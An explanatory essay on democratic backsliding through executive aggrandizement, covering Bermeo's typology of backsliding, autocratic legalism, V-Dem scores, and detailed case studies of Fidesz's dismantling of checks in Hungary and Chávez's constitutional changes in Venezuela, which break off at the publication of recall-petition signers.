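# Democratic backsliding through executive aggrandizement

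## What executive aggrandizement is and how it differs from a coup

Executive aggrandizement is the process by which an elected leader weakens, one after another, the institutions that limit the executive. The leader stays in office throughout, voting continues, and the courts stay open. Most of the steps are lawful, such as statutes, constitutional amendments, referendums and new rules about who appoints judges. Hungary after 2010, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, is the standard example. Scholars have found versions of the same process in Venezuela, Turkey, Poland and Ecuador, and lately in the United States.

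The term "executive aggrandizement" comes from the political scientist Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). Bermeo defines democratic backsliding as the weakening or removal, led by those in power, of any of the political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. This definition covers both a general who closes parliament and a president who rewrites the rules for licensing political parties. Some of the countries it covers become outright dictatorships, while others end up somewhere between democracy and dictatorship. Because such a broad term explains little, Bermeo sorted the cases by what the people in power do.

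Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, draw the line differently than she does. They worry about false positives, since healthy democracies also fight over district boundaries and voter registration. They count a case as backsliding only if at least two of three things decline: electoral competition, participation, and accountability, meaning that officials must explain themselves and that voters or other institutions can punish them. Under this rule, a government that had filled its constitutional court with loyalists and touched nothing else would not count yet, because it would have damaged only accountability, even though control of that court makes many later steps possible.

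### Six forms of backsliding

Bermeo distinguishes six forms, and her trends run to about 2014.

| Form | What happens | Trend, according to Bermeo |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended coup | Soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the government and set no date for leaving | Falling |
| Promissory coup | Plotters oust the government, say they are defending democracy, and promise elections | Rising as a share of coups |
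| Self-coup | A sitting elected leader suspends the constitution to seize full power at one stroke | Falling |
| Election-day fraud | Officials stuff ballot boxes or falsify the count | Falling |
| Strategic manipulation of elections | The government tilts the contest months ahead, for instance by keeping rivals off the ballot or packing the election commission | Rising |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader weakens the checks on the executive step by step, mostly by legal means | Rising |

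She finds that the probability that a democracy would face a coup of any sort reached a thirty-year low after 1995. It rose a little towards 2010 but stayed far below its level in the 1960s. Five elected leaders carried out self-coups in the 1990s, beginning with Alberto Fujimori in Peru in 1992, but she finds only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Western election monitors also reported blatant fraud less often, and one diplomat she quotes said that "only amateurs steal elections on election-day."

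Promissory coups made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards. The promises were mostly worthless. Bermeo followed twelve such coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012 and found that political and civil rights later improved substantially in just one country, Lesotho. Honduras held an election five months after its coup, but Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji waited more than six years for a credible one. The coup-makers or their favourites won half of the post-coup elections that Western observers judged acceptable. Bermeo lists cases of aggrandizement but does not count them, so its rise is the least measured of her trends.

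She argues that ambitious leaders changed methods because donors had begun to cut off aid after illegal seizures of power and observers had begun to watch polling stations. The new methods were harder for donors and observers to punish. Leaders were also defending themselves against rivals at home. In Ecuador, for example, opponents had forced each of the three elected presidents before Rafael Correa out of office early.

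Part of this picture is out of date. Soldiers have seized power since 2020 in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon, and twice in Burkina Faso, as Seydou Ouattara recounts in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Self-coups have also become more common again. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times, count 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the decade before December 2024, and more than four in five succeeded. They use a wider definition than Bermeo. Only about one in five of the leaders in their data suspended or annulled the constitution, and their list includes Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 US election. The wider definition explains why their total is larger, but not the recent increase, because they apply it to every decade.

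Even so, *Why Elected Leaders Subvert Democracy* (Stokes, 2026) treats erosion by elected officials, rather than military coups, as the main threat to democracy today.

### One night in Seoul, eight years in Quito

On 3 December 2024, at about 10:30 in the evening, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Just after one in the morning, all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to demand the repeal of martial law, and at about 4:30 he said on television that he would lift it, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. Legislators knew what had happened and when, and they had a single question to vote on.

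Ecuador is a case of executive aggrandizement. Correa won the presidency in 2006 and in 2007 asked voters whether to elect an assembly to write a new constitution; 82 percent said yes. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. In 2008, 64 percent of voters approved the new constitution. Correa then changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats, while his social programmes cut poverty and made him popular. By 2013 his party held 73 percent of the seats in the legislature and its strongest competitor less than 9 percent, and in December 2015 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Each step was approved by a vote or signed by an elected official, so it is hard to identify a day when anyone should have called for mass protests.

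For Bermeo, the defining feature of aggrandizement is that someone with an electoral mandate decrees the change, or some body votes on it, so the leader can present it as the people's will. Chin and Wright draw the same boundary when identifying coups. When Evo Morales of Bolivia got around his country's term limits in 2017 with the courts' approval, they judged it a possible blow to democracy but left it off their list because the procedure was constitutional.

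One form can also follow the other. The Hamburg research institute GIGA (2025) classifies Yoon's martial law as a self-coup but sees it as the culmination of years of backsliding, in which polarization and Yoon's politicization of the security services created the conditions for it.

### The checks

A check is any institution that can stop, review or expose what the executive does. The legislature can refuse the laws and money the government wants and can question its ministers. A constitutional court can strike down a statute that violates the constitution, even one that a large majority has just passed. Ordinary courts decide disputes between citizens and the state, so a judge can overturn an unlawful arrest or a rigged public contract. Prosecutors decide whether officials face trial, and auditors trace public money and publish what they find. An election body registers candidates, runs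 the vote and certifies the result, which keeps the government from controlling an election it is competing in. Independent media report all of this to voters, who could otherwise hardly know whom to punish at the polls.

A leader engaged in aggrandizement usually captures these institutions rather than abolishing them. The government fills them with loyalists or changes their rules, so they survive but no longer constrain anyone.

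### Autocratic legalism

Executive aggrandizement by legal means is called autocratic legalism, a term the political scientist Javier Corrales coined for Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela* (Corrales 2015) describes it as a mixture of the use, abuse and non-use of law. A government uses the law when it passes statutes that give the president new powers. It abuses the law when it enforces rules selectively, such as by fining a hostile newspaper and forgiving the fines once the editorial line changes. Non-use means breaking or ignoring rules still on the books, as when the ruling party overspends in a campaign and the regulator takes no action.

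Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, emphasizes the making of new law. In her account, legalistic autocrats win an election, then use their mandate and formally valid legislation to dismantle the constitutional system they inherited. She distinguishes legalism from constitutionalism. Legalism requires only that the right body enact a law by the right procedure, while constitutionalism also requires the law to respect liberal principles, such as limits on power and minority rights. A constitutional court can annul a law that meets only the procedural test, which is one reason some of these leaders target that court first.

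Opponents therefore cannot simply point to a broken rule. Corrales observes that the clause strengthening the executive often appears alongside others that give citizens real benefits, so citizens support the whole law. The changes are also technical, and few people will march over a court's jurisdiction or the procedure for drawing district boundaries. The judges and journalists who do protest are easy to dismiss as special interests or as servants of a discredited old order. Bermeo adds that aggrandizement happens where a supportive majority is already forming and the opposition is already weak, so opponents lack the numbers to resist when resistance would otherwise be easiest.

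The government can also cite precedent, since almost any single measure has a counterpart in some respectable democracy. Scheppele concedes that such a comparison can be accurate as far as it goes. Her example is electoral districts. American states gerrymander, but in fifty separate processes and with districts of nearly equal size. Germany lets the size of districts vary by up to 15 percent either way, but its proportional list seats bring the overall result back into line with the national vote. A leader who combines American gerrymandering with Germany's unequal districts, and leaves out both countries' safeguards, can rig an election.

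Bermeo acknowledges that some of the institutions under attack shield corrupt politicians or ruthless media owners, and that some leaders who attack them have a credible programme for including people whom the old order shut out. Defending every existing check on principle can discredit the defenders. Sound democracies also routinely change their election and media laws, so it is often impossible to prove bad intent from any one statute. The evidence comes from a series of changes, and the pattern becomes clear rather late.

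### Scores and counts

Such declines are usually measured with the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), a score from 0 (least democratic) to 1 that the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg publishes every year. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the index combines the quality of elections, including the freedoms of speech and association that make them meaningful, with the strength of the limits that the legislature, the courts, the rule of law and civil liberties place on the executive. A country therefore loses points if its judiciary is captured, even if its elections are fair. The scores rest on the judgements of country experts, and scholars dispute how far they can be relied on. The average country's score peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by a tenth. Hungary's fell by 0.45 points between 2009 and 2025. Coups lower scores faster.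 The six largest one-year falls since 2000 came from five military coups and one self-coup, in Tunisia.

V-Dem also sorts countries by type of regime. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections for the executive, but the elections, or the freedoms of expression and association around them, fall short of what democracy requires. This is now the most common type, and 46 percent of the world's people live under it. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral democracy has free and fair voting, and a liberal democracy also has effective checks and equal civil liberties.

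Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They found 44 countries "autocratizing", up from 12 in 2005. V-Dem uses that word for any substantial decline in democracy, whatever its cause or starting point. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. Eight of the 13 that are still democracies joined the list only in the last two years, so their declines are at an early stage.

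Not all 44 countries are cases of executive aggrandizement, although the report calls it the typical process of the past 25 years. Soldiers took over in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and in Peru the report points to the legislature instead of the president. The 15 breakdowns out of 28 also don't give the odds that a democracy will break down once it starts to decline, because the list includes only declines still under way. Brazil and Poland left the list after recovering, and Turkey after settling into stable autocracy.

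### Bermeo's optimism

Bermeo concluded from her typology that today's mix of types of backsliding is easier to reverse than the old one, and that the resulting dictatorships are shorter-lived and less harsh. She argued that gradual decline is less likely to be violent and leaves intact some institutions that can correct the others. As long as elections retain some competition, the opposition can win power back. Her data show that the regimes that replaced fallen democracies became milder and shorter-lived from the 1950s to the 2000s. But she left open whether the change in methods caused this, and her data cover only regimes that began before 2010, the year Orbán returned to office.

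She also pointed to two countries where the trend seemed to be reversing when she wrote in late 2015. In Venezuela the opposition had just won a legislative supermajority, and in Ecuador Correa had announced he would not run again. Ten years later, V-Dem classes Ecuador as an electoral democracy, while Venezuela is among the lowest-scoring countries in the world.

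## How Fidesz used a two-thirds majority to remove checks in Hungary, 2010 to 2022

Orbán returned to office after the April 2010 election. His party, Fidesz, ran on a joint list with the Christian Democrats, a small party that always votes with it. The list won 52.7 percent of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats (68.1 percent). Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and a single two-thirds vote could change any part of the constitution. In testimony to the Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors human rights in Europe, Scheppele (2013) traced the removal of checks that followed to the combination of an election law that produced disproportionate results and a constitution that was easy to amend.

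The election law dated from the negotiations that ended communist rule in 1989. Hungarians cast one vote for a local representative and another for a party list, and the formula corrected only weakly for the largest party's advantage in the local seats. *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (Scheppele 2022) recounts that in 1994 the Socialists turned 33 percent of the vote into 54 percent of the seats, and with their liberal partners they held 72 percent. To calm fears that former communists would undo the new order, the coalition added a clause to the constitution that barred parliament from starting to draft a new one unless four fifths of its members agreed. But a two-thirds majority could still repeal the clause, and Fidesz did so one month into its term.

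In its first year, the government amended the existing constitution twelve times. Individual MPs from the governing parties, rather than ministers, introduced many of the important bills, because the rules required public consultation only on government bills. A new rule allowed a two-thirds majority of parliament to end debate on any subject, and some constitutional amendments went from proposal to enactment in a few weeks.

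### The Constitutional Court

A Hungarian prime minister faces few checks other than the Constitutional Court. Parliament elects him, so he normally commands a majority there, and the country has no upper house and no federal states. The 1989 reformers therefore gave the court unusually broad powers. Anyone could ask it to annul a law, even one that had not harmed them, through a petition called an *actio popularis*. Petitioners challenged nearly every law, and opinion polls consistently ranked the court as the country's most respected political institution.

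Fidesz began by changing how Constitutional Court judges were chosen. Until 2010, a majority of the parties in parliament had to approve a nominee before the two-thirds vote, which kept a balance of views on the court. The Orange Files' *The Constitutional Court* lists the change to the nominating committee among the new government's first acts. After that change, a two-thirds majority could both nominate and elect judges without other parties' support. Parliament also enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and by March 2013 Fidesz had chosen nine of them. Scheppele found that the new judges almost always voted for the government's position, and that some gave no reasons.

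The government also narrowed what the court could hear. While the national debt exceeded half of GDP, which it did throughout this period, the court could not review tax and budget laws on most grounds. The government abolished the *actio popularis*, which had let anyone challenge a law. An individual now had to show that a law had injured him and that he had already tried the ordinary courts. Someone whose house had been seized could do this, but nobody could do it for a law on who appoints judges, because such a law has no particular victim. A quarter of the members of parliament, 97 in 2010, could still challenge a law without a particular victim. The Socialists and the small green party LMP together had 75 seats and the far-right Jobbik had 47, so a challenge needed signatures from both camps.

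Some of these changes looked like support for the court. When it lost the *actio popularis*, it gained the power to hear complaints from people who said the state had violated their rights, and a flood of complaints would create work for more judges. *Autocratic Legalism* notes that Turkey's government had also added judges and introduced individual complaints a year earlier, and that critics in both countries could not tell whether the changes were court-packing or a useful reform.

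Fidesz took about three years to capture the Constitutional Court, which was still ruling against the government in late 2012 and early 2013. The court struck down a new system of voter registration, restrictions on campaign advertising, and a law that punished homeless people for living in public places. In response, parliament passed the Fourth Amendment on 11 March 2013, adding 15 pages to the new 45-page constitution. Parliament did not revive voter registration, but the amendment wrote the advertising limits into the constitution and let parliament and local councils outlaw living in specified public areas. It also barred the court from judging whether later amendments contradicted the constitution's own principles, and voided the court's decisions from before 2012, which contained most of Hungary's case law on basic rights.

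The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, studied the amendment at the request of both the Council and the Hungarian government. In its *Hungary* opinion of June 2013, it described the practice of moving annulled rules into the constitution as systematic and concluded that this threatened to deprive the Constitutional Court of its main function.

### The Fundamental Law and the cardinal laws

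Fidesz had written the constitution that the court was by then interpreting. Members of the governing parties introduced the draft of the Fundamental Law on 14 March 2011, and parliament debated it for nine days. D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011) reports that parliament adopted it on 18 April by 262 votes to 44, with one abstention, and that the Socialists and LMP boycotted the whole process. It took effect on 1 January 2012 without a referendum.

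There was a reasonable case for a new constitution. Hungary had never replaced its communist constitution of 1949. Parliament had rewritten most of it in 1989, and the preamble described the result as temporary. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) welcomed the new text's basis in democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights. But the opinion criticized the rushed process and the lack of agreement with the opposition, and objected at length to the cardinal laws.

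A cardinal law is a statute that parliament can pass or change only with two thirds of the members present. Hungary had such laws before 2010, and the Commission listed several other European countries with similar laws, usually on matters such as elections or parliamentary procedure. The Fundamental Law, however, referred to cardinal laws more than fifty times, on subjects including family policy, pensions and taxation. A later government that won 55 percent of the seats on a promise to change the pension system could not keep that promise if the relevant rule was in a cardinal law. The Commission warned that elections would lose meaning as more policy moved out of reach of a simple majority, and that a party with two thirds could cement its preferences.

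Besides entrenching its policies, Fidesz gave its appointees terms longer than parliament's four years. The new constitutional judges serve twelve years. Members of the Media Council and the election commission serve nine, as does the head of the office that runs the courts, and members of the Budget Council serve six or twelve. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele (2012), in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, argued that the party had given itself maximum freedom of action while placing loyalists where they could veto what later governments did.

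The clearest example is the Budget Council, which can veto any budget that adds to the national debt. Parliament must pass a budget by 31 March each year, and if it misses the date, the president of the republic may dissolve it and call an election. A council full of one party's appointees could therefore veto a rival government's budget on 30 March, and a president allied with that party could then call a new election. They could repeat this after each election. Scheppele acknowledged that this might be an unintended result of a sincere attempt at budget discipline. She suggested that senior Fidesz politicians set a deadline for the council's veto, which would have removed the problem, but as of March 2013 they had not done so.

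She acknowledged that her account of these rules came from reading the law in the official gazette, so she could say what it permitted but not how officials were applying it.

### The judges and the chief justice

In 2011 parliament lowered the retirement age for judges, prosecutors and notaries from 70 to 62, starting on 1 January 2012. According to agediscrimination.info's *Commission v Hungary*, those already past 62 had to leave by 30 June 2012, and those who turned 62 during the year had to leave by 31 December. Hungarian judges rise through a civil-service career, so the oldest hold most of the senior posts. The change removed about a tenth of all judges, but a fifth of Supreme Court judges and more than half of appeals court presidents.

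Parliament elected the president of a new body, the National Judicial Office, by a two-thirds majority. The president could hire, promote, demote and discipline judges throughout the country, work that judges had previously overseen themselves, and could also move any case to a different court. The government said the transfers would relieve crowded courts. Scheppele followed them for a year and found that only a few dozen cases were moved from courts with thousands waiting, often to courts with backlogs of their own. The transferred cases included some of the most prominent ones involving opposition politicians.

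Two courts ruled against the retirement law in 2012, quickly for such cases. The European Commission opened proceedings on 17 January. Hungary's Constitutional Court found the law unconstitutional in July (D&T, *EU Court rules against Hungary on judges’ age*, 2012). On 6 November, the EU's highest court ruled that the law was unjustified age discrimination and out of proportion to its stated aims of a uniform retirement age and a better balance of generations (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges*, 2012).

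The government at first defied both courts. At the end of 2012 it agreed to take back the judges who wanted to return, but it had already filled all the leadership posts, and the returning judges got much less important ones. The European Commission (2013) put the number of judges and prosecutors forced out at about 274, and closed the case on 20 November 2013. The judgment rested on EU rules against age discrimination at work, which protected judges' employment but did not cover who ran the courts.

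András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, was too young to be affected by the retirement law. Parliament had elected him in 2009 for six years, after many years as Hungary's judge at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and he had publicly criticized the government's plans for the judiciary. The Fundamental Law renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria, and a new rule required its president to have served five years as a judge in Hungary, not counting Baka's years in Strasbourg. His term ended on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Early removal of Hungarian Supreme Court president violates Convention*. Parliament elected his successor by a two-thirds majority.

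Baka could not challenge his removal in any Hungarian court because constitutional provisions had ended his term. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights about this and about losing his post for his opinions. On 23 June 2016, in *Case of Baka v. Hungary*, the court's Grand Chamber agreed with him on both points, finding breaches of his right of access to a court and his freedom of expression (Cannoot 2016, *Baka v. Hungary*). By then it was too late for him to finish his term, which would have ended in June 2015.

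### Media

In 2010 the government withdrew state advertising from critical newspapers and broadcasters and threatened to end its contracts with companies that kept advertising in them. A new Media Council could impose ruinous fines for content. The prime minister appoints its chair, and the two-thirds majority elected all its members. The Constitutional Court exempted print media from some of the Council's powers.

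Losing state advertising hurt Hungary's critical outlets more than the fines did. Newspapers everywhere were losing money to the internet, so foreign observers could easily mistake these outlets' troubles for ordinary market failure. Once the outlets were weak, businessmen close to Orbán bought many of them cheaply, and state advertising resumed. The method depended on the owners' loyalty. Lajos Simicska, one of the most important owners, broke with Orbán after the 2014 election and turned his outlets against him, but later handed his companies over to Orbán loyalists.

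In 2018 owners loyal to Fidesz donated more than 500 media outlets to the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). The government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority. Opposition media survived, mainly as news websites, small newspapers and one streaming radio station. In the 2022 campaign public television gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister, Péter Márki-Zay, five minutes on a Wednesday morning to present his programme. Fidesz spent about ten times as much on political advertising as all its rivals together.

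### Emergency decrees

The government declared a state of danger, a type of emergency, when the Covid-19 pandemic reached Hungary in March 2020. Under the constitution, its emergency decrees lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them. On 30 March parliament voted 137 to 53 to extend them in advance for as long as the emergency lasted, and only the government could end the emergency. The same law made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread false or distorted claims that obstructed the response to the virus. In April one decree redirected half of the parties' state funding to a pandemic fund, and another took the vehicle tax away from local councils, six months after opposition parties had won Budapest and several other cities.

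The government gave up these emergency powers in June 2020. That November it declared a new state of danger, this one with a time limit that parliament repeatedly extended. In May 2022, as the pandemic emergency was about to expire, parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger. The government immediately declared one over the war in Ukraine.

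With two thirds of parliament, Fidesz hardly needed decrees to make law, but they let it avoid debate, a public record of the vote and delays in which opponents could organize. *From the Rule of Law to the Law of Rule* (2024) concludes that government by decree has replaced government by law, and describes the Hungarian state as a centrally directed criminal organization. The conclusion about decrees fits the years after 2020 better than the decade before, when Fidesz went to great trouble to pass laws through parliament.

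### The election law

The changes described so far depended on Fidesz keeping two thirds of the seats in parliament. It lost that majority for a time after by-elections in 2015, and in November 2016 a constitutional amendment on the settlement of migrants failed by two votes. But Fidesz held two thirds for most of the period, in large part because of the election law it passed in 2011.

The Fundamental Law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, which many Hungarians welcomed. Voters elect 106 members from single-member districts and 93 from party lists. The government drew the new districts in private and set their exact boundaries in a cardinal law. The districts ranged from about 60,000 to 90,000 voters, and the larger ones were in areas where the left was strong, so votes there counted for less. Scheppele cites a study by the Hungarian research institute Political Capital, which estimated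 that Fidesz would win ten more seats than the left if they received equal numbers of votes. With the new districts, Fidesz would have won the 2006 election, which it lost.

The law also abolished the second round of voting in districts. Previously, if nobody won more than half the vote, the leading candidates faced each other again, and opposition voters could unite behind one of them. Now the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

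The least visible change was in how votes transfer to party lists after the district count. The old law transferred losing candidates' votes to their parties' lists as partial compensation. The new law also transfers the winner's surplus votes, those beyond the number needed to beat the runner-up. Scheppele calls this "winner compensation".

In a district where the winner has 25,000 votes, the runner-up 15,000 and a third candidate 5,000, the losing candidates' votes go to their parties' lists, as before. The winner needed only 15,001 votes, so the other 9,999 go to the winner's list, although they have already helped to elect someone.

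The effect adds up across the country. Suppose all 106 districts vote this way and people choose the same party on the list ballot. If only the losers' votes were transferred, the winning party would hold 25,000 of every 65,000 votes in the list count, or 38 percent, which would partly offset its having won every district. Adding the surplus raises its share to 34,999 of every 74,999, or 47 percent, and its list seats from about 36 to about 43 of 93.

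Voting rules also differed for two groups of Hungarians abroad. Fidesz gave citizenship and the vote to ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, more than 450,000 of whom had registered by 2022. They could vote by post, though only for party lists, and at least 94 percent of their votes went to Fidesz in each election. Hungarians who had emigrated but kept an address at home, many of them educated opponents of Orbán, had to vote in person at an embassy or consulate.

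*How Viktor Orbán Wins* gives these results for Fidesz:

| Election | Share of list vote | Share of districts won | Seats (of 199) | Seats from winner compensation | Seats from voters in neighbouring countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 45% | 91% | 133 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 2018 | 49% | 86% | 133 | 5 | 1 |
| 2022 | 54% | 83% | 135 | 6 | 2.5 |

Without winner compensation, Fidesz would have won 127 seats in 2014, 128 in 2018 and 129 in 2022, a comfortable majority each time but short of the 133 of 199 needed to amend the constitution. This assumes that parties and voters would have behaved the same way under other rules, which nobody can know. Comparison with 2010 also suggests that the new rules helped Fidesz. Under the old law it needed 53 percent of the vote to win two thirds of the seats, and in 2014 it needed only 45 percent. The Electoral Integrity Project's *Elections in Hungary*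 also finds that the new rules, including the votes from neighbouring countries, helped secure the supermajorities of 2014 and 2018.

The opposition's obvious response was to run one joint candidate in each district, but Fidesz kept making that harder. A party that wanted a national list had to run its own candidates in at least 27 districts, and in 2020 parliament raised the number to 71. Parties could avoid this by sharing a list, but that raised the threshold for winning list seats from 5 percent of the vote to 10 percent for two parties and 15 percent for three or more. In 2014 one centre-left party stayed out of the alliance, and Scheppele estimates that this halved the number of districts the opposition won. In 2022 six parties, from the left to Jobbik, ran joint candidates and a single list.

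The united opposition lost the 2022 election by 20 points. A law of November 2021 had allowed people to register in a district where they did not live, and 157,551 voters were registered away from home. Officials mixed their ballots with those of emigrants, so nobody can say how many seats this changed. But the electoral formula cannot explain a 20-point lead in the list vote. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, Orbán presented himself as the candidate of peace. He had also sent pensioners an extra month's payment and frozen fuel and food prices. The united list won about a million votes fewer than its member parties had won separately in 2018, mainly because Jobbik's voters went to Fidesz. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe judged the election unfair, chiefly because Fidesz dominated the media and used state resources. The election law explains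 how Fidesz's majority became a supermajority, but its media dominance and use of state money are more relevant to the size of that majority.

Scheppele concluded at the time that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely as long as he controlled the election rules. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026) reports that this forecast proved wrong in April 2026.

### Fidesz's defence and the "Frankenstate"

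The government first defended its changes by pointing to its mandate. Voters had given it two thirds of parliament after Orbán promised drastic change. *Explaining Authoritarian Populist Behavior in Hungary* quotes a speech from three days before the 2010 vote in which he told voters they could wake up in another country on Monday. Scheppele replies that Fidesz never told voters it would replace the constitutional system, and that its popularity fell steadily once it set about doing so. Both claims can be true, since the promise of another country did not mention the Constitutional Court. Despite its falling support and the new constitution, Fidesz won the next three elections, which it had made less fair.

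The government's second defence was to compare its laws with those of other European countries. When the Venice Commission criticized the clause on living in public places, the government pointed to Belgian and Czech laws against setting up tents in towns. To defend the powers of the National Judicial Office, it said that Germany's justice minister appoints judges after merely consulting a selection committee. The Venice Commission answered that the German minister can appoint only federal judges, and only in accordance with the committee's choice.

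The Hungarian Government (2013) made some better points in its formal reply to the Commission. Many of the disputed clauses only authorized later laws, which the Constitutional Court could still review, and the Commission had judged the clauses without those laws. Hungary had used cardinal laws for more than two decades. The Commission had also softened parts of its draft after hearing from the government and welcomed its decision to abolish the transfer of court cases.

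Scheppele accepts that many of the individual rules exist elsewhere but argues that their effect depends on how they interact. She calls a state built this way a "Frankenstate", after Frankenstein's monster, which was stitched together from normal parts. Many countries have a fiscal council, and many let the head of state dissolve a parliament that cannot pass a budget. But if the council can veto the budget with no deadline for doing so, the two rules together can be used to remove a government. Similarly, a lower retirement age for judges is unremarkable unless one party's appointee chooses all the replacements.

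The argument that rules acceptable on their own can be harmful together could, if applied loosely, condemn any constitution, since all of them combine parts that would look odd elsewhere. It is convincing only when the critic shows which rules interact and what they allow together, as Scheppele does with the budget. The Venice Commission, which had praised much of the 2011 text, came to the same principle in 2013, when it said that a provision found in one constitution may not fit another because each balances its powers differently.

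The government's piecemeal concessions changed little. In the summer of 2012, under pressure from the Council of Europe, it limited the powers of the National Judicial Office's president by statute. Nine months later, the Fourth Amendment wrote the office into the constitution without those limits. The government gave up the transfer of cases in June 2013, but the office's president kept her nine-year term, and the court leaders appointed in 2012 kept their posts.

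## Venezuela from 1999, where a new constitution was followed by a packed court and rule by decree

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote. His allies held only about a third of Congress. Unlike Orbán's party in Hungary, they did not have enough seats to replace the constitution under its existing rules, because the 1961 text required a vote of both houses for any revision. Chávez therefore proposed a constituent assembly, an elected body that writes a new constitution, although the 1961 text made no provision for one.

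Chávez had good reasons to expect support. Output per worker had fallen by almost a third in twenty years. Two parties had dominated politics since 1958, and through Congress they chose the judges, the chief prosecutor and the election officials. Lawyers from across the political spectrum told Human Rights Watch that courts had often sold rulings to the highest bidder.

### The constituent assembly

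In January 1999, before Chávez took office, the Supreme Court ruled that a president could ask voters whether they wanted an assembly. According to Brookings' *Hugo Chavez's Constitutional Legacy*, it reasoned that the people's power to make a constitution was superior to the constitution itself. The court later tried to limit the effects of this ruling, holding that voters must also approve the assembly's rules, which Chávez had wanted to set alone, and that the 1961 constitution would bind the assembly. On 25 April, 82 percent voted yes, on a turnout of about 38 percent.

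The referendum also approved an unusual voting rule for the assembly. Venezuela had elected its legislators by proportional representation, but voters could now mark as many names as their state had seats, and the candidates with the most votes won. Zulia, for example, had 13 seats and 107 candidates. If 60 percent of its voters marked the same 13 names, those candidates would win every seat, whereas proportional representation would give them about eight.

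Voters elected another 24 members from a single national list, on which each voter could mark only ten names. Chávez put forward 20 candidates and recommended ten to voters in the eastern states and the other ten to voters in the west. This was risky because each candidate could then count on only about half of Chávez's supporters, but his opponents scattered their votes over dozens of names, and all 20 of his candidates won.

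Chávez's candidates took 65.8 percent of the vote on 25 July and 94 percent of the seats, according to Brewer-Carías in *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution Making Process*. Brewer-Carías is not a neutral source, since he was one of the few opponents to win a seat and later campaigned against the new constitution. But the Organization of American States' *Report of the Electoral Observation Mission in the Republic of Venezuela* (2000) gives nearly the same share of seats and describes an orderly vote with minor irregularities.

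The assembly first declared itself an "original" power with authority over every other body, although the Supreme Court had said it could not be one. In August it dissolved Congress and the state legislatures and set up a commission to purge the judiciary. The Supreme Court upheld these measures in October, and two months later the assembly dismissed almost all of the court's judges. The assembly had drafted the new constitution in about three months, and 72 percent of voters approved it on 15 December, with turnout again below half. The new constitution required nominating committees that included citizens' groups, but within a week of the vote the assembly appointed a new Supreme Tribunal, electoral council and chief prosecutor without them.

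The new constitution gave citizens new rights, including the right to recall a president halfway through the term. It also lengthened that term from five years to six, allowed one immediate re-election, abolished the Senate and ended public funding for parties. The president could now promote military officers without the legislature's approval, dissolve the legislature under certain conditions, and call a constituent assembly, which Chávez had done in 1999 although the previous constitution did not provide for it.

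### Decrees, a coup and a larger tribunal

The president could also issue decrees with the force of law for a fixed period if the legislature passed an enabling law. Corrales counts four such laws under Chávez, in 1999, 2000, 2007 and 2010. Chávez used the second to issue 49 laws, including a land reform and a tax increase on the state oil company. The legislature passed the fourth in December 2010, weeks before a new legislature took office in which his party narrowly lacked the three-fifths majority needed to pass an enabling law.

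The 49 laws set off mass protests, and on 11 April 2002 senior officers removed Chávez. The head of the main business federation took over and dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Tribunal by decree, a more abrupt step than any in Chávez's own programme. Loyal troops restored Chávez within 48 hours. The coup damaged the opposition for years because Chávez could now plausibly call his critics coup plotters.

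The opposition next sought a recall referendum, which required the signatures of 20 percent of registered voters. The tribunal did not reliably side with the government in the dispute that followed. In March 2004 one of its chambers ordered the electoral council to accept hundreds of thousands of disputed signatures, but another chamber overruled the order.

That May, Chávez's majority passed a law enlarging the tribunal from 20 judges to 32, much as Fidesz later enlarged Hungary's Constitutional Court. Supporters said the judges had too much work. Human Rights Watch interviewed four sitting judges and one former judge, who all said that at most three of the six chambers had trouble keeping up, yet the law added two judges to each of the six. All 20 sitting judges had won at least two thirds of the legislature's votes. Under the new law, a nominee who fell short of two thirds in three votes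 could be elected by a simple majority in the fourth.

Counting vacancies, the government filled 17 seats on the tribunal in 2004. The legislature could now also remove judges by a simple majority (Corrales 2024, *Venezuela's Autocratization, 1999–2021*). Corrales (2015) cites a finding that none of the 45,474 rulings the tribunal had issued since 2005 went against the government. Many of those cases must have been private disputes in which the government had no stake, so the total exaggerates the pattern. Even so, a tribunal that upheld no challenge to the state in nine years was not acting as a check on the government.

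### Maisanta

Signing a recall petition was a public act. More than 4.7 million people signed at least one of three petitions between late 2002 and the end of 2003. A pro-government legislator, Luis Tascón, published the names and identity numbers on his website, saying people could check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not."

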